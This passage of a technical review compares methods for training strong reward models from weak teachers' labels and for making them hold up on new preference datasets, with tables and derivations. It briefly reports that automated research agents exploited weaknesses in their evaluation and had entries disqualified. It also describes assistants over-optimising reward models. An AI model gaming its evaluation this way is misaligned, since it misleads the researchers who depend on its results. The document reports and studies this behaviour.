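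The theory of feature distortion predicts that stopping training early will not solve the problem, and Kumar and colleagues tested this on their image classifiers. They gave early stopping an unrealistic advantage by using the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and the learning rate. Average accuracy for full fine-tuning rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, while linear probing with the same advantage reached 67.1%.

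Lowering the LoRA rank from 16 to 8 halves the number of trainable weights. This limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in, but not how far it can move in each direction, so a rank-8 student can drift as far from the pretrained model as a rank-16 one. The lower rank helps the Llama student a little and harms the Qwen student more than early stopping does. The harm to the Qwen student suggests that spare capacity isn't its problem, since rank 8 should have helped if it were.

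The Qwen results on UltraFeedback are the best evidence that ANCHOR does more than reduce how much the student learns. There the naive student roughly ties with its teacher, and the three simpler controls score slightly or well below the teacher, while ANCHOR gains 4.69 points. But the confidence-based student gains 4.40 points, so again a student can get most of the benefit without a restraint. A lower learning rate would be another useful control.

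### Why going halfway back ruins a reward model

Weight interpolation takes a finished naive student and shrinks its update. If $W_0$ is a pretrained weight matrix and $\Delta W$ is what training added, the new matrix is

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the naive student, and with $\alpha = 0$ the layers are the pretrained ones. No further training takes place. One might expect a halfway model to keep half of what the student learned and half of what it lost. Instead it is nearly useless, as these source and target gains for three students show:

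| Student | Dataset | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 1.38 | −17.20 | −22.01 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 4.12 | 3.73 | −0.30 |
| | UltraFeedback | 4.80 | 5.32 | −10.01 | −15.39 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | −6.23 | −21.20 | −26.01 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −4.00 | −4.51 | −5.74 |
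| | UltraFeedback | 0.17 | −0.12 | −8.51 | −16.49 |
| Llama, RAIL | RAIL | 1.03 | 0.43 | −4.22 | −31.35 |
| | Anthropic Harmless | 2.44 | 1.94 | −2.48 | −13.62 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.04 | 0.80 | −1.89 | −33.15 |

The halfway Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gets 56.8% of HelpSteer3's test pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Le and colleagues report this collapse without explaining it, but the reward head is a likely cause. The head is new, and by the end of training it fits the hidden states that the full update produces. Shrinking the update changes those hidden states, so the head no longer fits them.

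A single linear layer makes the problem visible. Let $v$ be the trained head, $B_0$ the pretrained features, $\Delta B$ the update, and $\delta$ the difference between the two responses in a pair. The score gap after interpolation is

$$v^\top(B_0 + \alpha\Delta B)\,\delta = \alpha\,\underbrace{v^\top(B_0+\Delta B)\,\delta}_{\text{full student's gap}} + (1-\alpha)\,\underbrace{v^\top B_0\,\delta}_{\text{trained head on old features}}$$

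The loss at the end of training depends only on the first gap, so the second can have the wrong sign. Suppose the full student scores the better response 2 points above the worse one, while the trained head on the old features scores it 3 points below. The total gap is 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.75$, so the ranking is still right, but it falls to −0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which reverses the ranking.

Whether the interpolation also shrinks the head makes little difference, which is fortunate because the paper leaves this open. Halving the head halves every score and leaves every ranking as it was. (If the head started from random numbers and the interpolation moves it back towards them, some of that randomness returns and adds to the damage.)

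Accuracy falls more sharply than the linear formula predicts. If we treat the second gap as independent, normally distributed noise, large enough to bring accuracy down to 56.8% at $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula predicts about 66% at $\alpha = 0.75$, but the Llama student still scores 75.4% there. A network with 32 layers could behave this way because the changes compound. An effect that depends on changes to four layers in a row keeps 32% of its size when each change shrinks to 75% of its full size, but only 6% when each shrinks to 50%.

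The Llama student trained on RAIL holds up better. Its accuracy on RAIL is 85.0% at the halfway point and collapses only at $\alpha = 0.25$. It trained on fewer than half as many pairs as the HelpSteer3 student, so its update may be smaller and its head may still partly fit the pretrained hidden states.

Interpolation has a better record with image models. Kumar and colleagues cite concurrent work in which averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning eased the tradeoff between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. The model before fine-tuning was a "zero-shot" classifier, which could already do the task without training on it, so both sets of weights included a working head. A pretrained language model has no reward head, so it can't act as a reward model before fine-tuning. Fitting a new head after shrinking the fine-tuning update would be a fairer test of interpolation.

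Some target gains mean little. The collapsed Llama student at the halfway point beats its teacher by 3.73 points on Anthropic Helpful, a larger gain than the intact naive student's. But its accuracy is only 56.7%, while always choosing the longer response would score 59%. The teacher scores 53.0%, so even a nearly broken model can beat it. Early stopping, rank 8, interpolation to 75% and the headline version of L2-SP all score between 55.8% and 57.1%, below the length rule. ANCHOR scores 61.2%, two points above it. The net transfer score, which is −13.47 for the halfway student, is more informative here because it also counts losses on the source.

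### Fitting the head first

Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) avoids a mismatch between head and features from the other direction. It gives the head a good starting point, so that the features need not move while the head is still wrong. For a reward model there would be three steps:

1. Run the pretrained model once over the training pairs and store the final vector for each response.
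2. Fit a linear head to those vectors, using the teacher's soft labels.
3. Start ordinary fine-tuning from that head instead of a random one.

The first two steps need little computation because they change none of the network's weights. In experiments on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage half as many passes as plain fine-tuning, so that both methods used the same computing power.

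LP-FT matched or beat both fine-tuning and linear probing on all ten of Kumar and colleagues' shifted test sets. It did best even on a test set built to resemble the training data, with 93.5% against 92.3% for fine-tuning and 82.7% for linear probing. On familiar data, it had the highest accuracy on five of six datasets. The exception was a set of satellite photographs, on which LP-FT reached 51.8% and fine-tuning 56.5%, perhaps because the pretrained features suited such images poorly. LP-FT also did better than explicit regularisation on one animal dataset, though Kumar and colleagues say this comparison needs a more extensive study.

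All of those experiments used correct labels. The probing stage alone has also worked with a weak teacher's labels. Yao and colleagues used such labels to train linear heads on frozen hidden states, and the heads outperformed the teacher. Le and colleagues did not try the full method, but it would be easy to add to their comparison.

LP-FT may help less in reward modelling than in image classification, because it protects the features fully only if the probe already fits the labels and leaves fine-tuning nothing to correct. When Yang and colleagues trained a reward head on frozen features, it performed much worse than a fine-tuned model, even on familiar data. Fine-tuning from such a head would still have plenty of error to correct, and doing so would change the features. Adding an anchor might limit that change, as it did for the image models of Mukhoti and colleagues.

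### Limiting the size of the scores

The penalty that Hong and colleagues add to the Bradley–Terry loss does not refer to the pretrained model. For a batch of $n$ pairs it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\text{all } 2n \text{ responses}} r(x,y)\right)^2$$

which is zero when the scores average zero.

Hong and colleagues measured how the penalty changed the hidden states' effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread. With the plain loss, an eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on the unfamiliar benchmark RM-Bench. They interpret this gap as overfitting, with the training data compressed into fewer directions than new data occupies. With the penalty, the effective rank was 33.5 on the training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench.

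The more stable hidden states did not raise overall accuracy on RM-Bench, which went from 70.1% to 70.0% with the strongest penalty. That penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hardest pairs, where the responses differ only subtly, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy pairs. The training data was a synthetic preference dataset with no weak teacher, so the penalty's effect on a weak-to-strong student is unknown.

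### Keeping the ability to generate text

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) from Yang and colleagues lets the weights and hidden states move, provided that the model can still produce text from them. Its loss combines the two aims:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default, or 0.001 with a plain linear head like the one Le and colleagues use. In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{text}}$ is low when the text output gives the preferred response a high probability.

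The text loss comes from imagining an opponent. Suppose someone trains an assistant $\pi$ to get the highest score it can from the reward model $r$, without moving too far from its original version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its objective is

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A reward model that gives high scores to odd responses lets this assistant reach a high $J$. Yang and colleagues therefore look for the reward model that minimises $L_{\text{reward}} + \gamma\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The derivation has four steps.

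1. The best assistant has a known formula, $\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ leaves only the average of $\beta\log Z$.
3. The preference loss depends only on gaps between scores, so one can shift all the scores until the preferred responses average zero. The average of $\beta\log Z$ then equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the preferred responses.
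4. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, making this small means making $\log\pi^*$ large for the preferred responses. This is the ordinary loss for teaching a model to write them.

In the derivation, the reward model's own scores determine $\pi^*$, but GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with a separate text output, connected to the reward head only through their shared hidden states. The derivation therefore motivates GRM but does not prove that it resists such an opponent. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty that raised the scores of preferred responses directly. With 40,000 training pairs, it scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary reward model and 78.7% for GRM. The shared hidden states therefore seem to matter more than the opponent.

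With 400,000 pairs, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8%. Its advantage grew with less data, and GRM with 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model trained on ten times as many. An ensemble of three ordinary models reached only 76.8% with the larger dataset and 72.2% with the smaller one. GRM also raised the RewardBench average of a seven-billion-weight Mistral model with a linear head, trained on 40,000 pairs, from 68.2% to 78.3%. Much of that gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy on these questions is volatile, however, and softening the training labels slightly, with no text loss, raised the same model's accuracy on them to 79.7%.

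GRM seems to help partly by teaching the model to produce responses like those in the preference data, not only by preserving what it learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues tested a version that replaced the preferred responses in the text loss with an equal amount of general pretraining text. With 400,000 preference pairs, this version did about as well as standard GRM. With 40,000, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, better than the ordinary model but 4.2 points below standard GRM.

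That fits with Burns and colleagues' finding that generative fine-tuning on the comparison data helped. Their result is also the closest evidence that a text loss could help when the teacher is weak, although they did not test it on a new dataset.

GRM would need a small change for weak-to-strong training, because its text loss uses the preferred response, which would be identified only by the teacher's labels. The Llama teacher mislabels about 26% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so its errors would affect the text loss as well as the preference loss. Training on the text of both responses, as Burns and colleagues did, would keep these errors out of the text loss.

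### Heavier optimisation and noisy labels

Yang and colleagues tested GRM and other reward models by using each to choose among up to 405 responses. They trained each model on 20,000 pairs labelled by a stronger "gold" reward model, which also judged the results. With a Mistral-based GRM, the gold score rose by 1.5 from its starting point, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model.

The second test used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an assistant against each reward model. It omitted the usual penalty that keeps an assistant near its original version, which made the test harder. With ordinary reward models, gold scores soon began to fall while the reward model's own scores kept rising. One assistant, trained against the lowest score from an ensemble of three, ended up repeating the same two words. With GRM, both scores rose together.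 GPT-4o then compared final responses to 100 prompts and rated those from GRM-trained assistants better by 68 to 27 with Gemma reward models and by 73 to 21 with Mistral ones.

The shift in these tests differs from a change of dataset. The training and test prompts come from the same collection, and the gold model applies the same labelling rule throughout. Only the responses become unusual, as the assistant searches for high scores. GRM's success shows that it can cope with strange responses, but gives little evidence of how it would perform when two datasets disagree over which response is better.

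In a final test, Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the 20,000 training labels at random. Most of the other reward models became easier to exploit, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall markedly afterwards. The error rate is almost the same as that of HelpSteer3's Llama teacher, although the errors here were random rather than made by a weak model.

Random flips differ from a weak teacher's mistakes, though. No feature of the text predicts a random flip, so a model can fit the wrong label only by memorising that pair, and any method that makes memorising harder will help. Yang and colleagues warn that random flips may not represent real labelling errors. A weak teacher's mistakes often follow a pattern in the text, which a student can learn without memorising anything. For example, a teacher might pick the longer of two answers whenever it cannot identify the correct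 one. A pretrained model almost certainly represents length already, so the student could learn this rule with little change to its weights or hidden states. Staying close to the pretrained model would then do little to prevent this, and the labels themselves would need fixing.

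## Can better weak labels solve the problem instead?

Making weak labels closer to the source dataset's gold labels can solve only a small part of the problem, because about four fifths of the shortfall on a new dataset would remain even with the gold labels themselves. To do more than that on average, a method probably needs labels that depend less on the source dataset. Of the methods Le and colleagues tested, SEAM comes closest to this, but its students are so much less accurate overall that they still do worse on new datasets than naive students. Other researchers report larger gains from combining several weak teachers or from correcting labels with the strong model's own judgements, but none of them separately reports a reward model's accuracy on a preference dataset it did not train on.

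### Mixing the student's predictions into the labels

The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced, trains the student partly on its own predictions. For each pair of responses, let $q$ be the teacher's probability that response A is better and $p$ the student's. Let $h$ be 1 if $p$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, which turns the student's prediction into a firm choice. The simplest form of the loss is

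$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(q,p) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(h,p)$$

where $\text{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own choice counts. EleutherAI points out that this is the same as ordinary training on a mixed label:

$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,h$$

Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.7, with $\alpha$ and the threshold both at 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student down to 0.3 and reverse its choice. The mixed label is 0.65, so the student still prefers A. If the student had started at 0.45, its choice would have been B and the mixed label 0.15.

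With these settings, the mixed label always falls on the student's side of 0.5. However confident the teacher is, its label for a pair can't reverse the student's choice on that pair, though training on other pairs can. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, the mixed label favours the other response if the teacher gives it a probability above two thirds. If the student's early predictions reflect what it learned in pretraining, the loss protects correct judgements from the teacher's mistakes, but it reinforces early predictions from an untrained head or a shortcut just as strongly.

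In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the confidence loss hardly changes transfer. Its mean gain in target accuracy over the naive student is 0.10 points, with increases in nine of the 24 source–target pairs and decreases in 15. It also lowers accuracy on the source datasets by about half a point. The confidence-based student scores below its teacher on five targets, compared with one for the naive student.

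With the confidence loss, the four pairs with HelpSteer3 as the source gain 3.0 points on average, while the other 20 lose 0.5. Weak labels did unusual harm to students trained on HelpSteer3, so the confidence loss might work by repairing that harm. But weak labels also lowered the scores of the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless, by 3.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 4.2 on RAIL, and the confidence loss lowered them by a further 3.8 and 1.0 points.

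EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps, even without a change of dataset. Its researchers used Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets, four of which were too easy to be informative. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21, and 21 coin flips would give 16 or more heads only 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also consider the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the differences must have been larger, on the whole, on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse. Burns and colleagues saw a much bigger benefit with larger students, so the confidence loss may help more with models beyond eight billion parameters.

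### Relabelling and filtering with the student's own features

EleutherAI also tried several ways of cleaning the labels before training. In one, the researchers trained a student, used it to relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. In another, they fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's hidden states and trained the student on those classifiers' predictions. In a third, they dropped the examples, usually 10% of the data, on which such a classifier disagreed most with the teacher. None of these methods consistently improved on ordinary training. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks.

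Lang, Huang and Li argue in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that some weak labels harm the student, and they propose using weak supervision selectively. This is compatible with EleutherAI's results, because harmful labels can be hard to find, since either the classifier or the teacher may be wrong when they disagree.

### The strong model argues and the weak model chooses

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to letting a strong model correct labels at all. Suppose a user asks for the assistant's opinion on immigration policy, and the gold label favours the response that declines to give one. A strong model that has not been taught this norm may confidently prefer the response with an opinion, because it seems more helpful, and overwrite a correct label. Their method, SEAM, has the strong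 model supply reasons but leaves the choice to the weak model:

1. The strong model picks one of 11 principles, such as "Objective", "Logical" or "Privacy Protection", and writes a rationale that applies it to the two responses.
2. SEAM scores the rationale by how decisive it is. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the strong model's choice after reading the rationale, which gives 0 for an even split and 0.53 for a 90–10 split.
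3. The strong model adds more principles one at a time. If a new one lowers the score, SEAM goes back and tries another, and it stops after a second failure at the same step.
4. The weak model reads the last rationale that raised the score and picks the better response.
5. SEAM discards the half of the pairs with the least decisive rationales. The strong student trains on the weak model's choices for the rest.

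The strong model still has a lot of influence. It writes everything the weak model reads about the pair except the responses. The score determines which rationale the weak model sees and which pairs are kept, but it measures how confident the strong model is rather than whether it is right.

Li and colleagues tested SEAM on six preference datasets, with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the weak model and Qwen2-7B as the strong one. The weak model labelled 54.6% of pairs correctly alone and 60.7% with SEAM's rationales. Discarding half of the pairs raised the accuracy of the remaining labels to 66.3%. The strong model alone reached 59.0%, so its knowledge could account for most of the improvement on the full data, without dividing the work between the two models. Dividing the work helped most on Anthropic Harmless, where SEAM reached 51.0% and the strong model alone 45.2%. On the two helpfulness datasets,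 the strong model alone did slightly better.

Students trained on SEAM's filtered labels averaged 60.1% on held-out data from the same datasets, compared with 56.0% for naive students and 67.8% for students trained on gold labels. How the strong model presents its reasons seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) found that debate between strong models can help a weak model extract trustworthy information on language tasks. But in the preference tests by Li and colleagues, a weak model that read a debate labelled only 50.5% of pairs correctly.

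### What SEAM gains and loses on new datasets

Le and colleagues tested SEAM across datasets and found a sharp trade-off between performance on the source dataset and performance on others. The Llama student trained on SEAM's labels for HelpSteer3 beats its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful and by 6.25 on UltraFeedback, but falls 15.67 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3 itself. It scores 58.36% there, only slightly better than the 56% it would get by always choosing the longer response. In ten of the 12 source settings, the SEAM student scores below its teacher on the source dataset.

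The full results suggest a reason. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Llama students on each helpfulness dataset, by the dataset their training pairs came from.

| Tested on | Labels | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on Anthropic Helpful | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Naive | 75.74 | 68.85 | 70.27 |
| | SEAM | 58.36 | 58.25 | 58.80 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Naive | 54.42 | 72.60 | 62.74 |
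| | SEAM | 62.91 | 56.43 | 62.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Naive | 68.69 | 70.49 | 76.68 |
| | SEAM | 70.14 | 65.05 | 68.29 |

The naive student does best on the dataset it trained on, but the SEAM student has no such advantage. On HelpSteer3, the SEAM student scores about 58% whichever dataset it trained on. Averaged over both model families and all six test datasets, the accuracy gap between the best and worst training datasets is 8.5 points for the naive student and 2.6 points for the SEAM student.

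We would expect this if SEAM's labels depend little on each dataset's own labelling rule. SEAM applies the same 11 principles to every dataset, and in the original version the weak model is an ordinary chat model that never trains on the dataset's gold labels. If the version in the transfer experiments works the same way, its students learn roughly the same general idea of a good response from every dataset.

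| Student | Average on source | Average on target |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 79.2 | 73.9 |
| Confidence-based | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| SEAM | 71.5 | 72.2 |

SEAM eliminates the drop from source to target, and its students do slightly better on new datasets than on their source datasets. But they score 1.7 points lower than naive students on the new datasets, and 11 of the 24 target results are below the teacher's. A weak teacher trained on one dataset's gold labels evidently learns a good deal that also applies to the others, and SEAM's students lose that benefit.

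This also helps explain why SEAM looked better in its original tests. The untrained weak model in those tests got 61.1% of Anthropic Helpful's pairs right, so there was a lot of room for the rationales to help. The teachers that Le and colleagues trained on that dataset score about 70%.

In seven of the 24 pairs, SEAM's student beats the larger model trained on the source dataset's gold labels. The largest lead is 9.2 points, for Qwen from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the pair in which anchoring did harm. Labels that depart from the source dataset's rule can therefore transfer better than correct ones, but it is hard to know when they will. For Qwen from RAIL to Anthropic Harmless, SEAM's student trails the gold-trained model by 12.6 points.

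### Several weak teachers on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues address labels that get worse because the teacher does not know the material. As in their ImageNet experiment, the data changes before the teacher labels it, which is a different problem from a new test dataset. Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one:

1. Train several weak teachers, usually three, on the original data with gold labels. They differ only in their random seed. They are about equally accurate on familiar data but vary much more on unfamiliar data.
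2. Have every teacher label the student's training data. Start the student on only the examples where all the teachers choose the same answer, with the average of their predictions as the label.
3. After 10% to 50% of the training steps, switch to all the examples. From then on, training adjusts the teachers' weights as well as the student.

For an example $x$, let $f_i(x)$ be teacher $i$'s prediction and $\theta_i$ its weight. The student's label is $\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)$, and the weights add up to 1. If the student stays fixed for a moment, the loss is

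$$L = \sum_i \theta_i\, C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the average cross-entropy between teacher $i$'s labels and the student's predictions. If the three values of $C_i$ are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls when weight moves to the first teacher. Training therefore favours whichever teacher the student already matches best.

This process uses no gold labels, so it finds the most accurate teacher only if the student's predictions are closest to that teacher's. Starting with agreed examples makes this more likely. Otherwise, the weight could go to a teacher whose predictions happen to resemble the student's poor early ones. In their theoretical analysis, Jeon and colleagues assume that the teachers' combined prediction resembles the best teacher's. In their image experiments, the most accurate teacher usually ended up with the highest weight.

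In the ImageNet experiment, averaged over two sets of runs, naive students did worse than their teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. With a published AlexNet as the teacher, the student did worse on six kinds. When Jeon and colleagues retrained AlexNet's final layer to get several different teachers, the student did worse on 14. RAVEN cut this to two, frost and glass blur, but most of its gains were small, and it recovered more than 6% of the gap to the ceiling on only two kinds. On three datasets with natural changes, such as photographs from new cameras or scans from new hospitals, RAVEN with three teachers recovered 16% of the gap, compared with 10% for a plain average of the teachers and 2% for the naive student.

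For preferences, Jeon and colleagues trained assistants instead of testing reward models. Small Qwen reward models labelled pairs of responses, and a Qwen model with seven billion weights learned from those labels through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains an assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model at that step. GPT-4o then compared the assistant's responses from before and after this training. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new responses, in percent.

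| Teachers' data → student's data | Weak model | Naive | Plain average of teachers | RAVEN | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful → Anthropic Harmless | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Summaries → human-like conversation | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |
| Anthropic Harmless for both | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

RAVEN leads in all three rows, but not by much. The harmlessness test has 1,000 samples, so a win rate of 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than RAVEN's lead over a plain average in the first row. The naive student's win rate is almost the same with helpfulness teachers (61.4%) as with harmlessness teachers (61.5%), but the comparison is unfair because the run with the change of data had three times as much training data.

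In this form, RAVEN is unlikely to fix transfer to a new preference dataset. Teachers trained on the same gold labels with different seeds would mostly learn the same labelling rule and the same shortcuts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a judgement holds elsewhere. Teachers trained on different preference datasets would be more useful. Jeon and colleagues tried the equivalent with images, training each teacher on data from different cameras, hospitals or years. RAVEN recovered 10.5% of the gap and a plain average recovered 5.5%, while the naive student fell below its teacher. The image students trained only a final layer on frozen features, so these results don't show how RAVEN would work when the features can change.

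### What automated researchers found

The largest reported improvement comes from Wen and colleagues' AI agents. The agents' best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method tuned by human researchers. The humans had tuned four approaches: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the strong model's answers without labels, and training it to write critiques that help the teacher. The test data included two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

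Each of the five agent-designed methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail uses the strong model or the teacher's confidence to judge which weak labels to trust.

| Method | How it treats the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Favours labels that match a pattern in the strong model's hidden states, then tunes the student to give the same answer when the responses swap places | 0.93 |
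| EM posterior | Replaces labels with a combination of the teacher's and the base model's judgements | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's hidden states | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens labels on examples the student fails to learn | 0.62 |

Overlap density is similar to the filtering that failed for EleutherAI, but it combines four signals instead of one and discards half the data instead of a tenth. It also came out of a long search guided by scores based on gold labels, which may explain more of the gap in results than those design differences do.

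The top-scoring method in the table includes a consistency check that would not help with the reward models in the transfer experiments. The check rewards a student for giving A over B the same probability whichever response comes first. A model that reads both responses together can fail this check, but these reward models score each response separately and would always pass, because the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the same probability in either order.

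### Relabelling from the base model's judgements

EM posterior is the clearest attempt to fix the labels themselves. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untouched strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders. Its answers give a first estimate, called the prior, and their spread shows how stable that estimate is.
2. Estimate how often the teacher errs on each kind of pair. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average answer and its stability, and whether the two models agree.
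3. Combine the teacher's label with the prior using Bayes' rule, and train the student on the result.
4. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, recompute the labels, and repeat. The agents' version does two rounds.

Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.8, but the teacher picks B. On pairs like this one, the teacher picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new label is

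$$P(\text{A better}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

so the method overturns the teacher's choice. If the teacher were more reliable on such pairs, picking B 10% and 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.31 and B would remain the preferred response.

The method depends on the base model's judgement being useful. If the base model gives A and B equal chances, the first calculation returns 0.30, which is the teacher's choice with some doubt added. Wen and colleagues think this is roughly why the method brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. They had asked the base model only for a one-token answer, A or B, and letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. Anthropic's summary of the study says the method tried on Sonnet 4 was the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as EM posterior, which performed well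 below the best method.

The base model's judgements could help with transfer because they do not come from the source dataset. They would pull the labels towards a more general idea of a good response, as SEAM's principles do, but only where the teacher is unreliable, which might avoid some of SEAM's losses on the source dataset. However, the method estimates the teacher's reliability on source pairs, so a teacher that consistently follows the source dataset's rule would look reliable even where another dataset's annotators would disagree with its labels.

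### How far the agents' methods carried over

Wen and colleagues don't report separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar test data, so the students' PGR on unfamiliar data could be much higher or lower than the overall 0.97. If the two parts contributed equally to the gap, 0.97 could be the average of 1.20 on the HelpSteer pairs and 0.74 on the outside benchmarks, or the reverse. The agents also exploited weaknesses in the evaluation, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

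The agents' best method worked on other kinds of task. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it was twice as good as the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code. In both cases the researchers trained new students on weak labels for the new task and adjusted the training settings, so the results show that a training method can transfer to new data, not that a finished reward model can.

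Testing on unfamiliar data does not always expose methods that suit only one dataset. In mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that some methods relying on patterns in the dataset also did well on out-of-distribution questions. A shortcut that works on both the source and target data looks like genuine transfer. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets, then testing them on new ones.

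A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did much of this for other alignment failures. Agents developed training methods against ten problems, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method with no improvement on one of them scored zero. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and reported its results separately. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The study did not involve weak teachers, but the same scoring would prevent a large gain on HelpSteer3 from hiding a failure on Anthropic Helpful.
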